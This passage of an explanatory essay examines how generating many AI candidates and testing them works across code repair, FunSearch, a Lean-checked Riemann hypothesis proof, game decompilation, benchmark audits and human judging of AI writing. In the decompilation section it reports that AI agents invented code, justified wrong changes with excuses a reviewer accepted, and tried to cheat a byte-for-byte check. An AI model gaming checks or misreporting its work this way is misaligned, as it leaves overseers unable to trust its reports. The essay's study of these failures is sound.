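| At random | 45.8% |
| A model chooses among all ten | 52.0% |
| The edit that passes the most model-written tests | 53.0% |
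| A model chooses among the three that pass the most tests | 55.6% |
| The same, but the model can write and run more tests | 57.4% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests choose | 69.8% |

The best practical method recovered a little under half of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly. It cost $132 of the run's $2,292 total, while writing the edits took about 60%. Selection also worked on other systems' edits. When the researchers added edits from the four leading entries on the benchmark's public ranking, the pool contained a correct edit for 80.8% of issues, and their method found one for 66.2%, compared with 62.8% for the best single entry.

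Code without ready-made tests is therefore harder to check than the sorting function but easier than the wedding poem. A model can write a fairly good test for a bug, because a program can reproduce the bug when it runs. But if the model misinterprets the bug report, it may write a wrong edit and a test that the edit passes. Sampling ten edits and ten tests helps only if the misinterpretations differ.

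### Letting the best programs seed the next round

When the test returns a score rather than a pass or fail, a system can use cumulative selection, building on its best attempts instead of starting each one from scratch. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, did this with a language model.

The user supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates. FunSearch then repeatedly takes a couple of high-scoring programs from its database, places them in a prompt in order of quality, and asks the model for the next version. The evaluator runs and scores each new program. If the program runs properly, it goes into the database and may be used in a later prompt.

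One of FunSearch's problems concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points on a grid, where each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Mathematicians want to find the largest one possible. The model wrote a short function that ranked the points, rather than listing a set directly, and a fixed program added them in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The evaluator then counted the points in the set. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, when the largest known had 496.

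A search needs far fewer draws if it can keep partial progress. Suppose a better program needs ten particular improvements, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a draw. The chance of getting all ten in one independent draw is 1 in 10^20. If each improvement raises the score, the search can keep it and look for the next, which takes about 100 draws per improvement, or 1,000 altogether. Real problems are usually harder, because an improvement may lower the score until another one joins it. To avoid getting stuck, FunSearch ran several separate populations of programs, called islands, and periodically restarted the worst islands with programs from the best.

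AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor to FunSearch, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch changed one short function at a time. It also gives the model more information about how earlier programs performed. For multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, it found a procedure with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. On the hexagon-packing problem, it reduced the outer hexagon's side length from 3.943 to 3.931.

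By DeepMind's comparison, FunSearch used millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve, which used stronger models, needed only thousands. Both systems needed an evaluator that gave slightly better programs slightly higher scores.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's model. The proof was written as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper.

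A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several proof checkers accepted the steps. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which finished without errors and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

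None of this required anyone to understand the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reports that Alpöge's short description of the method made no sense to experts. One of them wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". People only had to agree on what the theorem meant, and its statement was short and already written.

The published accounts describe Claude and Levent Alpöge developing the proof together, rather than Claude trying thousands of candidates until Lean accepted one. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a note in which Alpöge recalls bringing together two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work towards a situation where they might apply. Claude then supplied many of the surprising steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. The note's timeline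 runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to the proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November.

Others also stress the human guidance. Quanta Magazine observes that the result, unlike other recent mathematics by AI, seems to have required its human guide's expertise. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone. Marcus has long been sceptical of AI, but the enthusiasts' accounts agree with him on this point. At least one earlier attempt failed, since Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked to resolve the hypothesis, produced a different new result instead.

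The proof is therefore strong evidence for the value of a reliable test. Claude may well have tried and discarded many steps, and producing 17 million lines of Lean very likely required running the checker repeatedly. But the proof is weak evidence for the value of drawing many independent candidates, because a mathematician chose the direction and the attempts built on one another.

OpenAI's mathematics from the previous month needed less direction. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, puts the number at 706. However, a single prompt can set off any number of attempts that the user doesn't see.

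### Rebuilding the source code of games

Companies normally ship games as machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. Decompilation means reconstructing source code from it. In matching decompilation, the strictest form, the new source code must compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* credits much of AI's recent success at decompilation to that requirement, which lets a coding agent check its own work for hours without a person grading it.

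*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a team of AI agents rebuilding a first-person shooter, first without such a check and then with one. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They covered about 80% of the game, which started up, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts. The reviewer could compare the code with the original, but when an agent justified a change in a comment, the reviewer tended to accept the excuse.

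The team had relied on a judge when it could have used a test. Heumann concluded that the project needed an automatic pass or fail for each function, and the team added a byte-for-byte comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the agents at first tried to cheat this check. It identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from 2009. After three months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched the original exactly. Some of the functions that didn't match may still behave correctly, since different bytes can produce the same behavior.

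The agents relied heavily on repetition, and the project consumed an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens. But most of their attempts built on earlier ones rather than being independent samples. An agent that fails to match a function can see where its bytes differ from the original and change that part, so it resembles the farmer adjusting the fertiliser more than the thief guessing a bank code. A function also doesn't necessarily take thousands of tries. The model in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* had instructions to give up on a function after more than ten attempts without progress, though it sometimes carried on.

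Stronger models need fewer attempts. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of challenges in analysing compiled programs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of them on one attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% and 99.2%. Giving the older model three more attempts raised its score much less than switching to the newer model did.

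An agent with a reliable check can also work unattended through the night. The programmer Simon Willison discusses a project to decompile *Snowboard Kids 2*, in which the share of matching code rose from 20% to 25% in about eleven weeks. The project's developer then set Claude to work through the functions automatically, and the share reached 45% in about two more weeks. That pace was unlikely to last, because the script chose the simplest functions first.

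The check only partly explains this success. According to TechSpot, volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games that AI helped to finish. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced in October that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The site's administrator still wrote that AI speeds up decompilation when it has "the right guidance, human input, and code reviews".

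The administrator also complained about people who used AI to rush out barely working ports of games to other machines. A port has to differ from the original, so its quality cannot be judged by a byte-for-byte comparison. Heumann's team had wanted to modernise its game and port it to other systems, but postponed that to focus on reproducing what the original did.

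## When a candidate passes the tests and is still wrong or not worth having

A function that compiles to the same bytes as the original is certain to behave the same way. Few programs have such a strict check. Most have a handful of unit tests, and a wrong program can sometimes pass them all.

### How far to trust a pass

In the leap-year repair, one of the tests checked that 2100 has no 29 February. If the programmer had forgotten that test, an edit that makes every fourth year a leap year would have passed, although it gets 2100 wrong.

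Let p be the share of candidates that are right, and f the share that are wrong but pass. If the tests accept every right candidate, the share that passes is p + f, so the chance that a passing candidate is right is

P(right | passes) = p / (p + f)

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that something passes, but the chance that a passing candidate is right stays at p / (p + f). This is also true if a script stops at the first pass. The chance that it stops at draw k with a right candidate is (1 − p − f)^(k−1) × p, and adding this up over every k gives p / (p + f) again.

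If 2% of the edits are right and 1% make the mistake about 2100, then on average 3% pass, and two-thirds of those are right. After 10,000 draws, about 300 edits pass, and about 100 of them are still wrong.

On a harder problem, p might be 0.1% while f stays at 1%. Of 1,000 candidates, about eleven pass and one of those is right. Someone who takes the first candidate that passes will therefore be right only about 9% of the time, even though coverage at 1,000 draws is 63%. For 90% of passing candidates to be right, f would have to fall to about 0.011%, so the programmer would need new tests that catch about 99 of every 100 wrong programs that now pass.

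Extra candidates can help if the programmer compares the ones that pass. Running three passing calendar edits on a few thousand dates would show that they give different results for 2100, and the programmer could then look up the rule. Comparing them helps because it leads to a new test. Taking a majority vote would be riskier, especially on the harder problem, where most of the passing programs are wrong.

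### Why weaker models could not catch up

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. Both sets have extended versions with many more tests per task. They selected candidates with the original tests, then used the extended ones to check which were correct. They drew at least 200 candidates per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP.

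Some of the false positives were ordinary mistakes. Code Llama 7B, asked to sort number words such as "three" and "one", wrote a program that dropped repeated words. An input with a repeated value, such as [2, 2, 1], exposes the same fault in a function that sorts numbers. Another model's program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also cut off their decimals, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests missed this because they used only whole numbers.

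Weaker models had a smaller p, and their passing candidates were more often wrong. For many of these models, candidates that passed the original tests were right less often than a single, unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap. Poor tests on some tasks caused most of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing candidates were right.

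The researchers also asked how many attempts are worth making when mistakes are penalised. They gave a right answer 1 point, subtracted between 0 and 8 points for a false positive, and gave 0 points if no candidate passed. When the penalty was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even with no penalty for computation.

This is consistent with the formula, in which the number of attempts makes no difference, because the formula describes a single task. Tasks vary in difficulty, and later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where a pass is weaker evidence that the candidate is correct.

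The paper includes a simplified model of this process, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. An attempt is right 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of tasks, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests let through a quarter of wrong answers, so an answer that passes is right 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. The table shows the results for 1,000 tasks.

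| Attempt | Tasks still open | Share of these that are hard | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 42% | 559 | 110 |
| 2 | 331 | 83% | 85 | 61 |
| 3 | 184 | 97% | 28 | 39 |
| 4 | 117 | over 99% | 16 | 25 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, because the third lets through more wrong answers than right ones. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. At ten times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good, so the model is useless for the job.

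Stroebl and colleagues do not estimate how much harm a bug does in practice, and they could not explain why false positives increased much more slowly with extra attempts for some model families than for others. Their numbers also come from old models and very short programs, and a current model would solve nearly all of the tasks on the first attempt. But the ceiling applies to any model on any task where f is above zero, and people tend to use many attempts on tasks that are hard for the model they have.

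In a separate experiment, the researchers told models to follow style rules, such as a naming convention, a maximum line length or a comment on every line. Programs with bugs that the tests missed broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and every rule. Untidy code may therefore be a weak warning of such a bug.

### Writing stricter tests

The most direct remedy is to reduce f by adding tests, as the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP do. But new tests can have bugs too. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP tasks where, across all models, every candidate that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a fault in how the extended tests compared large numbers.

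A test that rejects right programs also makes a pass less reliable, unless it rejects at least as large a share of the wrong programs that would otherwise pass. Suppose a test rejects half of the right calendar edits and none of the wrong ones. The share of candidates that are right and pass falls from 2% to 1%, while the share that are wrong and pass stays at 1%, so the chance that a passing edit is right falls from 67% to 50%.

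Both kinds of fault turn up in benchmarks that developers rely on. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out suspicious tasks from the 731 in the public set. Researchers working with AI agents then judged 200 tasks broken, while software engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken.

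The engineers found that on 9.4% of tasks the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Other tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, which a correct program would match only by luck. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its advice to use the benchmark. It adds that such flaws are now easier to find because models can inspect tests and failed attempts in detail. Stronger models may therefore reduce f both by writing fewer wrong programs and by helping people write better tests.

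### Working code that maintainers reject

Even complete tests of behaviour leave out much of what programmers want from code. Other people have to read it, change it and fit it into the rest of the project. In an open-source project, maintainers decide whether a proposed change is good enough to merge into the main version.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects. It passed the tests written for the original human solutions 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and considered none ready to merge.

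Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, too few to show much about how often passing code is fit to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one still did not do its main job properly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one. The original maintainers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue, so the agent would have saved them time, but less than its test results suggest.

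A larger comparison followed in METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project) written by five models. Nearly all the models' changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

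METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the models' changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

The formula for trusting a pass also applies here, with "right" replaced by "fit to merge". If half of the passing changes are fit to merge, generating a thousand more gives a maintainer a longer list to read, and half of that list will still be unfit.

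Some of the rejected changes had bugs that the tests didn't catch, or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of acceptable changes hardly rose, but many more of the rejected changes failed only on code quality, an improvement that a count of merged changes would not show.

Models may still be able to write code that maintainers want. In this comparison they had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better instructions to fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do much better. Programs can also check some of what was missing, such as formatting.

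It is harder to write a test for how the maintainers judged the human-written changes. They rejected almost a third of these changes, which their own projects had once accepted, yet rated the human-written changes on average as about 90% of the way to being ready to merge. They seem to have agreed that the work was nearly good enough but differed over the last details, much as people do when choosing a poem.

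### Theorems that are valid but trivial

A proof checker reduces f to almost zero when the aim is a valid proof. But if the theorem must also be one that mathematicians would want, f includes the infinitely many valid statements that nobody needs. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a short script generated and a computer verified. It is an equation that involves Euler's identity, the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, and simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2.

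The paper models the search for valuable mathematics as a game. F is the set of all statements that the checker accepts, and H is the subset that is valuable. The generator is never given H. The literature contains a share α of H, and an opponent reveals it one statement at a time. In each round, the generator receives the statements revealed so far, can run the checker on any statements, and outputs a new one. The output may be invalid, valid but trivial, or valuable. The generator's coverage is the share of H that it eventually outputs before the opponent reveals it.

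Li and colleagues first prove that the checker does not help a generator learn which statements are valuable. Suppose two mathematicians agree on which statements are valid but disagree on which ones matter. The checker gives the same answers whichever of them is right, so only examples of valuable work can settle the question. The checker does make it safe for a generator to explore widely, because it ensures that the generator's mistakes are trivial theorems rather than false statements.

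The main theorem concerns how much the generator can cover in a specially constructed family of hard cases:

- If it outputs only finitely many trivial statements, its coverage is at most α/2.
- If it may output infinitely many, its coverage can reach 1 − α/2.

If the literature contains 40% of valuable mathematics (α = 0.4), these limits are 20% and 80%. The opponent can always reach about half of the valuable mathematics in the literature first, which leaves the generator with α/2. To reach the remaining 1 − α, which is not in the literature, the generator has to go beyond its examples, and those examples fit different ideas of what is valuable. Some of its guesses will therefore be trivial, however long it has been learning.

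The trivial statements can still be a tiny minority, because the theorem allows a generator that produces about √N of them in its first N outputs, or 1,000 in the first million. So the theorem does not show that most machine-made mathematics has to be worthless, although the paper calls the trivial statements a flood. The theorem also describes infinite runs against the worst possible opponent. In a more structured model of mathematics, the paper shows that a generator can learn what is valuable from examples without having to produce any trivial statements.

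Two of the model's simplifications matter more for aesthetic tasks. The model keeps H fixed, so its mathematicians never disagree about a theorem's worth or change their minds. Coverage, like pass@k, also counts a valuable statement as soon as the generator outputs it, although in practice someone has to read the output and decide whether it is valuable.

### Rationing experts' attention

Most research papers do not come with a formal proof, so experts have to judge both whether a result is right and whether it deserves attention. Two institutions that rely on these experts changed their rules in 2026 because of AI.

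On 1 October, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris explains that before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many anyone could submit.

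Gault (2026) reports that arXiv complained of receiving more "thin papers of narrow scope", as well as sets of papers made from a single study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up a disproportionate amount of the volunteer moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers could wait days or weeks.

The limit saves moderators' time because a program can enforce it, but it applies regardless of quality. A researcher with three good results in a month must hold one back, while another can post two thin papers. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much human moderators can handle rather than on how much science people are doing. This is a fair criticism, though the shortage of moderators' time is also what led to the limit.

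STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose measures aimed more directly at whether papers are worth having. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anyone cares about it. The committee worries about wrong proofs, but it also expects many more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

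For the 2027 conference, each author may appear on at most five submissions. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but the committee expects reviewers to use it to support, not replace, their own judgement.

The previous two STOC conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 were likely for 2027, and the public list shows 1,665. Reviewing that many papers takes a lot of time even when every proof is correct. Much of the work is still checking correctness, however, so the submission counts do not show how much of it is judging a paper's worth.

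The videos are clearer evidence that worth is part of the problem. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for 20 to 30 minutes on the main results, why they are interesting, and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must give the talk in person. The video is evidence submitted with each candidate, like prime factors that can be multiplied to check a factorisation, except that a person has to assess it. Watching all 1,665 videos would take more than 550 hours. Reviewers do not have to watch any, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. A correct proof of an important theorem can therefore be rejected because its author failed to explain why it matters.

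## Using people as judges

When no program can identify the good poems, someone has to read them all. We then need to know whether a second reader would reach the same judgement and whether irrelevant factors can affect the first reader's. The answers determine how many readers a selection step needs and how much their choices can improve the results.

### Trained readers and general readers

Hume wanted qualified judges to set the standard of taste. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) measured how far such judges differ from other readers. The researchers recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing, to compete with the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

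Writers and models worked from the same brief to write up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. The brief contained twenty sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen. Writers produced three passages for each of fifty authors, and each passage was paired with an AI one, making 150 pairs.

The 28 writers then acted as expert judges, though never of their own work, alongside 516 general readers with college degrees. Three experts and 19 general readers saw each pair, without knowing who had written which passage, and chose the better-written one. They also chose the passage closer to the author's style, this time with the author's own passage in front of them, and explained each choice in two or three sentences. This round and a second, in which the models had extra training on the authors' books, produced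 10,920 judgements in total. The table gives the results for writing quality.

| AI passages written by | Readers | Odds ratio | Share choosing the AI passage | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with the brief only | Experts | 0.13 | about 27% | 0.41 |
| Models with the brief only | General readers | 1.82 | about 57% | 0.08 |
| Models trained on the author's books | Experts | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
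| Models trained on the author's books | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI passages. It divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since a reader must choose one or the other, the odds ratio for a share p choosing AI is

OR = (p / (1 − p))²

This formula reproduces the shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues give for the second round, and applying it to the first round gives the two figures marked "about" in the table. Squaring the odds makes a preference look stronger than it is. The paper describes the experts' first-round choices as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing, but an odds ratio of 0.13 means they chose the human passage about 73% of the time.

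Kappa measures how often judges agree beyond chance. If P_o is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and P_e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

If readers choose each kind of passage equally often, chance alone gives 50% agreement. A kappa of 0.41 then means two experts agree on about 70% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.08 means two general readers agree on 54%.

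The general readers still had a clear preference as a group. They favoured AI in 57% of their 2,850 first-round judgements of quality, which is very unlikely to be luck. A publisher could use that figure to decide whether to buy prose from a model or from MFA writers. It would not help anyone choose among 1,000 passages from the same model, because that depends on readers agreeing about particular passages, and these readers hardly did.

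Agreement may be low because readers want different things from a passage, because they are careless, or because the two passages are about equally good. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected lay judges to agree less than experts because lay tastes are more diverse. The judges' written explanations also suggest that the two groups were looking at different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion study with the same 28 experts and 131 lay judges, the lay judges mostly wrote about flow, organisation and clarity, and often praised a passage for being easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner life of characters, imagery and syntax.

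Giving readers something to compare against may help them agree. In the first round, the experts had the original passage to look at when they judged closeness to the author's style, and their kappa was 0.58, compared with 0.41 for quality. The general readers' kappa was nearly the same for both, at 0.10 for style and 0.08 for quality. Someone choosing a wedding poem could try this by showing every reader a poem the couple already love.

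### The reversal after fine-tuning

In the second round, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned the generator, giving a finished model further training on a narrow set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the passages from their descriptions. They left the original passages that the writers had been asked to emulate out of the training data.

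Each of the 30 models wrote one new passage, which the researchers paired with the three human passages for that author. Experts now preferred the AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style. General readers preferred it 70% of the time for quality and 80% for style. The experts' result for quality is the least certain of these, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%.

The experts also agreed more than before about which passage in a pair was of higher quality, with a kappa of 0.67, even though their overall preference was now closer to an even split between the human and AI passages. This is encouraging for human selection because it suggests that trained readers can find the better of two good passages, and that a second trained reader would usually agree.

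However, none of the improvement came from selection, because each fine-tuned model wrote only one passage. For these readers, then, much of the trouble in the first round came from the generator. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words cost a median of only $81 per author, before any human editing.

The first round also used three models and 50 authors, while the second used only GPT-4o and 30 authors, and all the second-round results rest on 30 AI passages. The passages were short and the brief supplied the events, so neither side had to invent or sustain a story. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that readers preferred the AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors, but this count pools both groups, and 21 of the 24 people who read each pair were general readers.

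It is also hard to tell whether the experts disliked the first-round passages for being badly written or for sounding like AI. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of those passages but only 3% of the ones written after fine-tuning. In the first round, the higher Pangram rated the likelihood that a passage was AI-written, the less the experts tended to like it. Cliché density explained about 16% of that relationship, and three measured features of style together explained about 25%. The rest may come from faults that nobody measured, or the experts may have recognised AI writing and marked it down. If they did, the comparison was not fully blind for those best able to recognise it.

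In the companion study, the expert preference was 82.7% for human writing in the first round and 62% for AI writing after fine-tuning. The table shows the same reversal, but with shares closer to 50%. This may be because the companion study counts each pair once, by the majority vote of its three experts. The percentages would then correspond to 124 of 150 pairs and 56 of 90. Lay judges preferred the AI writing in both rounds.

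### What a label does to a verdict

Readers outside such experiments usually know, or think they know, who wrote what they are reading. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested the effect of that belief in *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports that 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that a person or an AI had written the story, sometimes falsely.

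Readers gave the AI stories higher ratings on average. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) puts the difference at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Yet readers also gave a story higher ratings if they believed a person had written it, whoever the real author was. An earlier version of the study, with 1,498 readers, also found both effects.

This study is weaker than its number of readers suggests, because it used only three stories of each kind. About 280 people read each story, so each story's average rating is precise. But if one of the three human stories happened to be dull, the human average would fall, and recruiting another thousand readers would not change that. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT can write stories that readers rate above some published human ones, but it is weaker evidence about AI and human stories in general.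 Chakrabarty and colleagues used far more passages, though much shorter ones, and their general readers also tended to prefer the AI writing. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

In two further experiments, 905 people read one human and one AI story on the same theme and guessed which was which. They were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The 40% is odd, since random guessing would score about 50%. Perhaps many readers assumed that the better story was the human one. Experience with AI improved readers' accuracy, but familiarity with fiction did not.

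Other research finds a similar penalty for the AI label. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first five, participants rated ChatGPT's poems and stories, which varied in emotional tone, in whether they used the first or third person, and in whether the characters were people, animals, aliens or robots. The penalty appeared throughout. It averaged 6.2%, according to University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, and the researchers' attempts to reduce it had little success. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that people favoured supposedly human writing by 13.7 percentage points, and that AI models acting as judges favoured it by more.

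For generate-and-test, the label matters less than these figures suggest. If all 1,000 poems come from one model, a reader who dislikes AI writing will probably mark all of them down, and their ranking will stay much the same. The label becomes a problem when the pile also includes human work, or when someone uses the ratings to decide whether the best AI poem is good enough, so readers should not know the source in those cases.

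Learning a passage's source can also change people's standards for judging writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their writers, who learned that they had preferred passages written by AI. Some began to doubt their criteria for good writing. Others decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. Readers can reasonably care about those things, but a selection step that judges only the text can't detect them.

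Blind preferences also don't show what people will buy. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions another study by Tuhin Chakrabarty, of more than 14,000 self-published titles. In that study, books with signs of AI generation sold fewer copies than those by human authors. Buyers may have noticed the AI writing and avoided it, or people who publish AI books may put less effort into covers, editing and advertising.

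### How many readers to average

A reader's rating of a poem reflects both the quality that other readers would also see and the reader's own taste and mood. Averaging several readers' ratings reduces the effect of individual taste and mood while keeping the shared judgement.

Suppose that any two readers' ratings of the same poems correlate at r. We can then treat a share r of the variation in one reader's ratings as common to all readers, and the remaining 1 − r as peculiar to that reader on that day. Averaging k readers leaves the common part as it is and divides the rest by k. The reliability R of the average, meaning the share of its variation that comes from the common part, is therefore

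R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910. Solving it for k gives the number of readers needed:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

A common target for reliability is 0.8. If single ratings correlate at 0.4, reaching that target takes 0.8 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.2) = 6 readers. If they correlate at 0.1, it takes 0.8 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 36 readers. At fifteen seconds a poem, rating all 1,000 wedding poems would take 6 readers a combined 25 hours or so, and 36 readers about 150 hours.

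The kappas of 0.41 and 0.08 can't be used as r in the formula, even though they are close to these two correlations. Kappa describes how often readers made the same choice between two passages, whereas r describes how closely their scores rise and fall together over a whole set of candidates. Kappa also depends on the pairs. If every pair had set a very good passage against a very bad one, the same readers would have agreed almost perfectly. Finding r requires several readers to rate the same sample of candidates, and fifty poems and a handful of readers would be enough for a rough estimate.

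When reading time is fixed, assigning more readers to each poem means judging fewer poems. Suppose there is time for 1,000 readings, and that the common part of quality follows a bell curve. The table shows how far above average the chosen poem will be, in standard deviations of that common quality.

| How the readings are divided | Ratings correlate at 0.4 | Ratings correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
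| 1,000 poems, 1 reader each | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| 200 poems, 5 readers each | 2.41 | 1.64 |
| 50 poems, 20 readers each | 2.17 | 1.87 |
| 10 poems, 100 readers each | 1.53 | 1.47 |

Each figure is the expected score of the best of N draws from a bell curve, multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If readers agree fairly well, it is best to have a few people read each of a couple of hundred poems. If they hardly agree, someone who generated 1,000 poems would do better to have twenty people read each of 50 poems and discard the other 950 unread.

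Trained readers are expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts $75 to compare the quality of ten pairs of passages, or $7.50 per pair. A knockout tournament among 1,000 such passages would cost about $7,500 with one expert per comparison and $22,500 with three. Generating the passages would cost about $14 at the study's price of $3 per 100,000 words.

### Taste that readers do not share

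The formula treats all disagreement as error. That would be reasonable for unit tests or thermometers, but people judging art disagree partly because they like different things.

Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018) found in *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture* that people agreed much more about images of faces and landscapes than about images of architecture and works of art. The study did not include writing, but poems are also cultural products, so we might expect readers to agree less about them than about faces.

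Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More: Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?*, found that even for faces, private taste affected judgements of attractiveness about as strongly as shared taste. Earlier researchers had mistaken the reliability of a group's average rating for evidence that individuals largely agreed. An average can be reliable even when individuals agree little. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 36 readers whose ratings correlate at only 0.1 produce an average with a reliability of 0.8.

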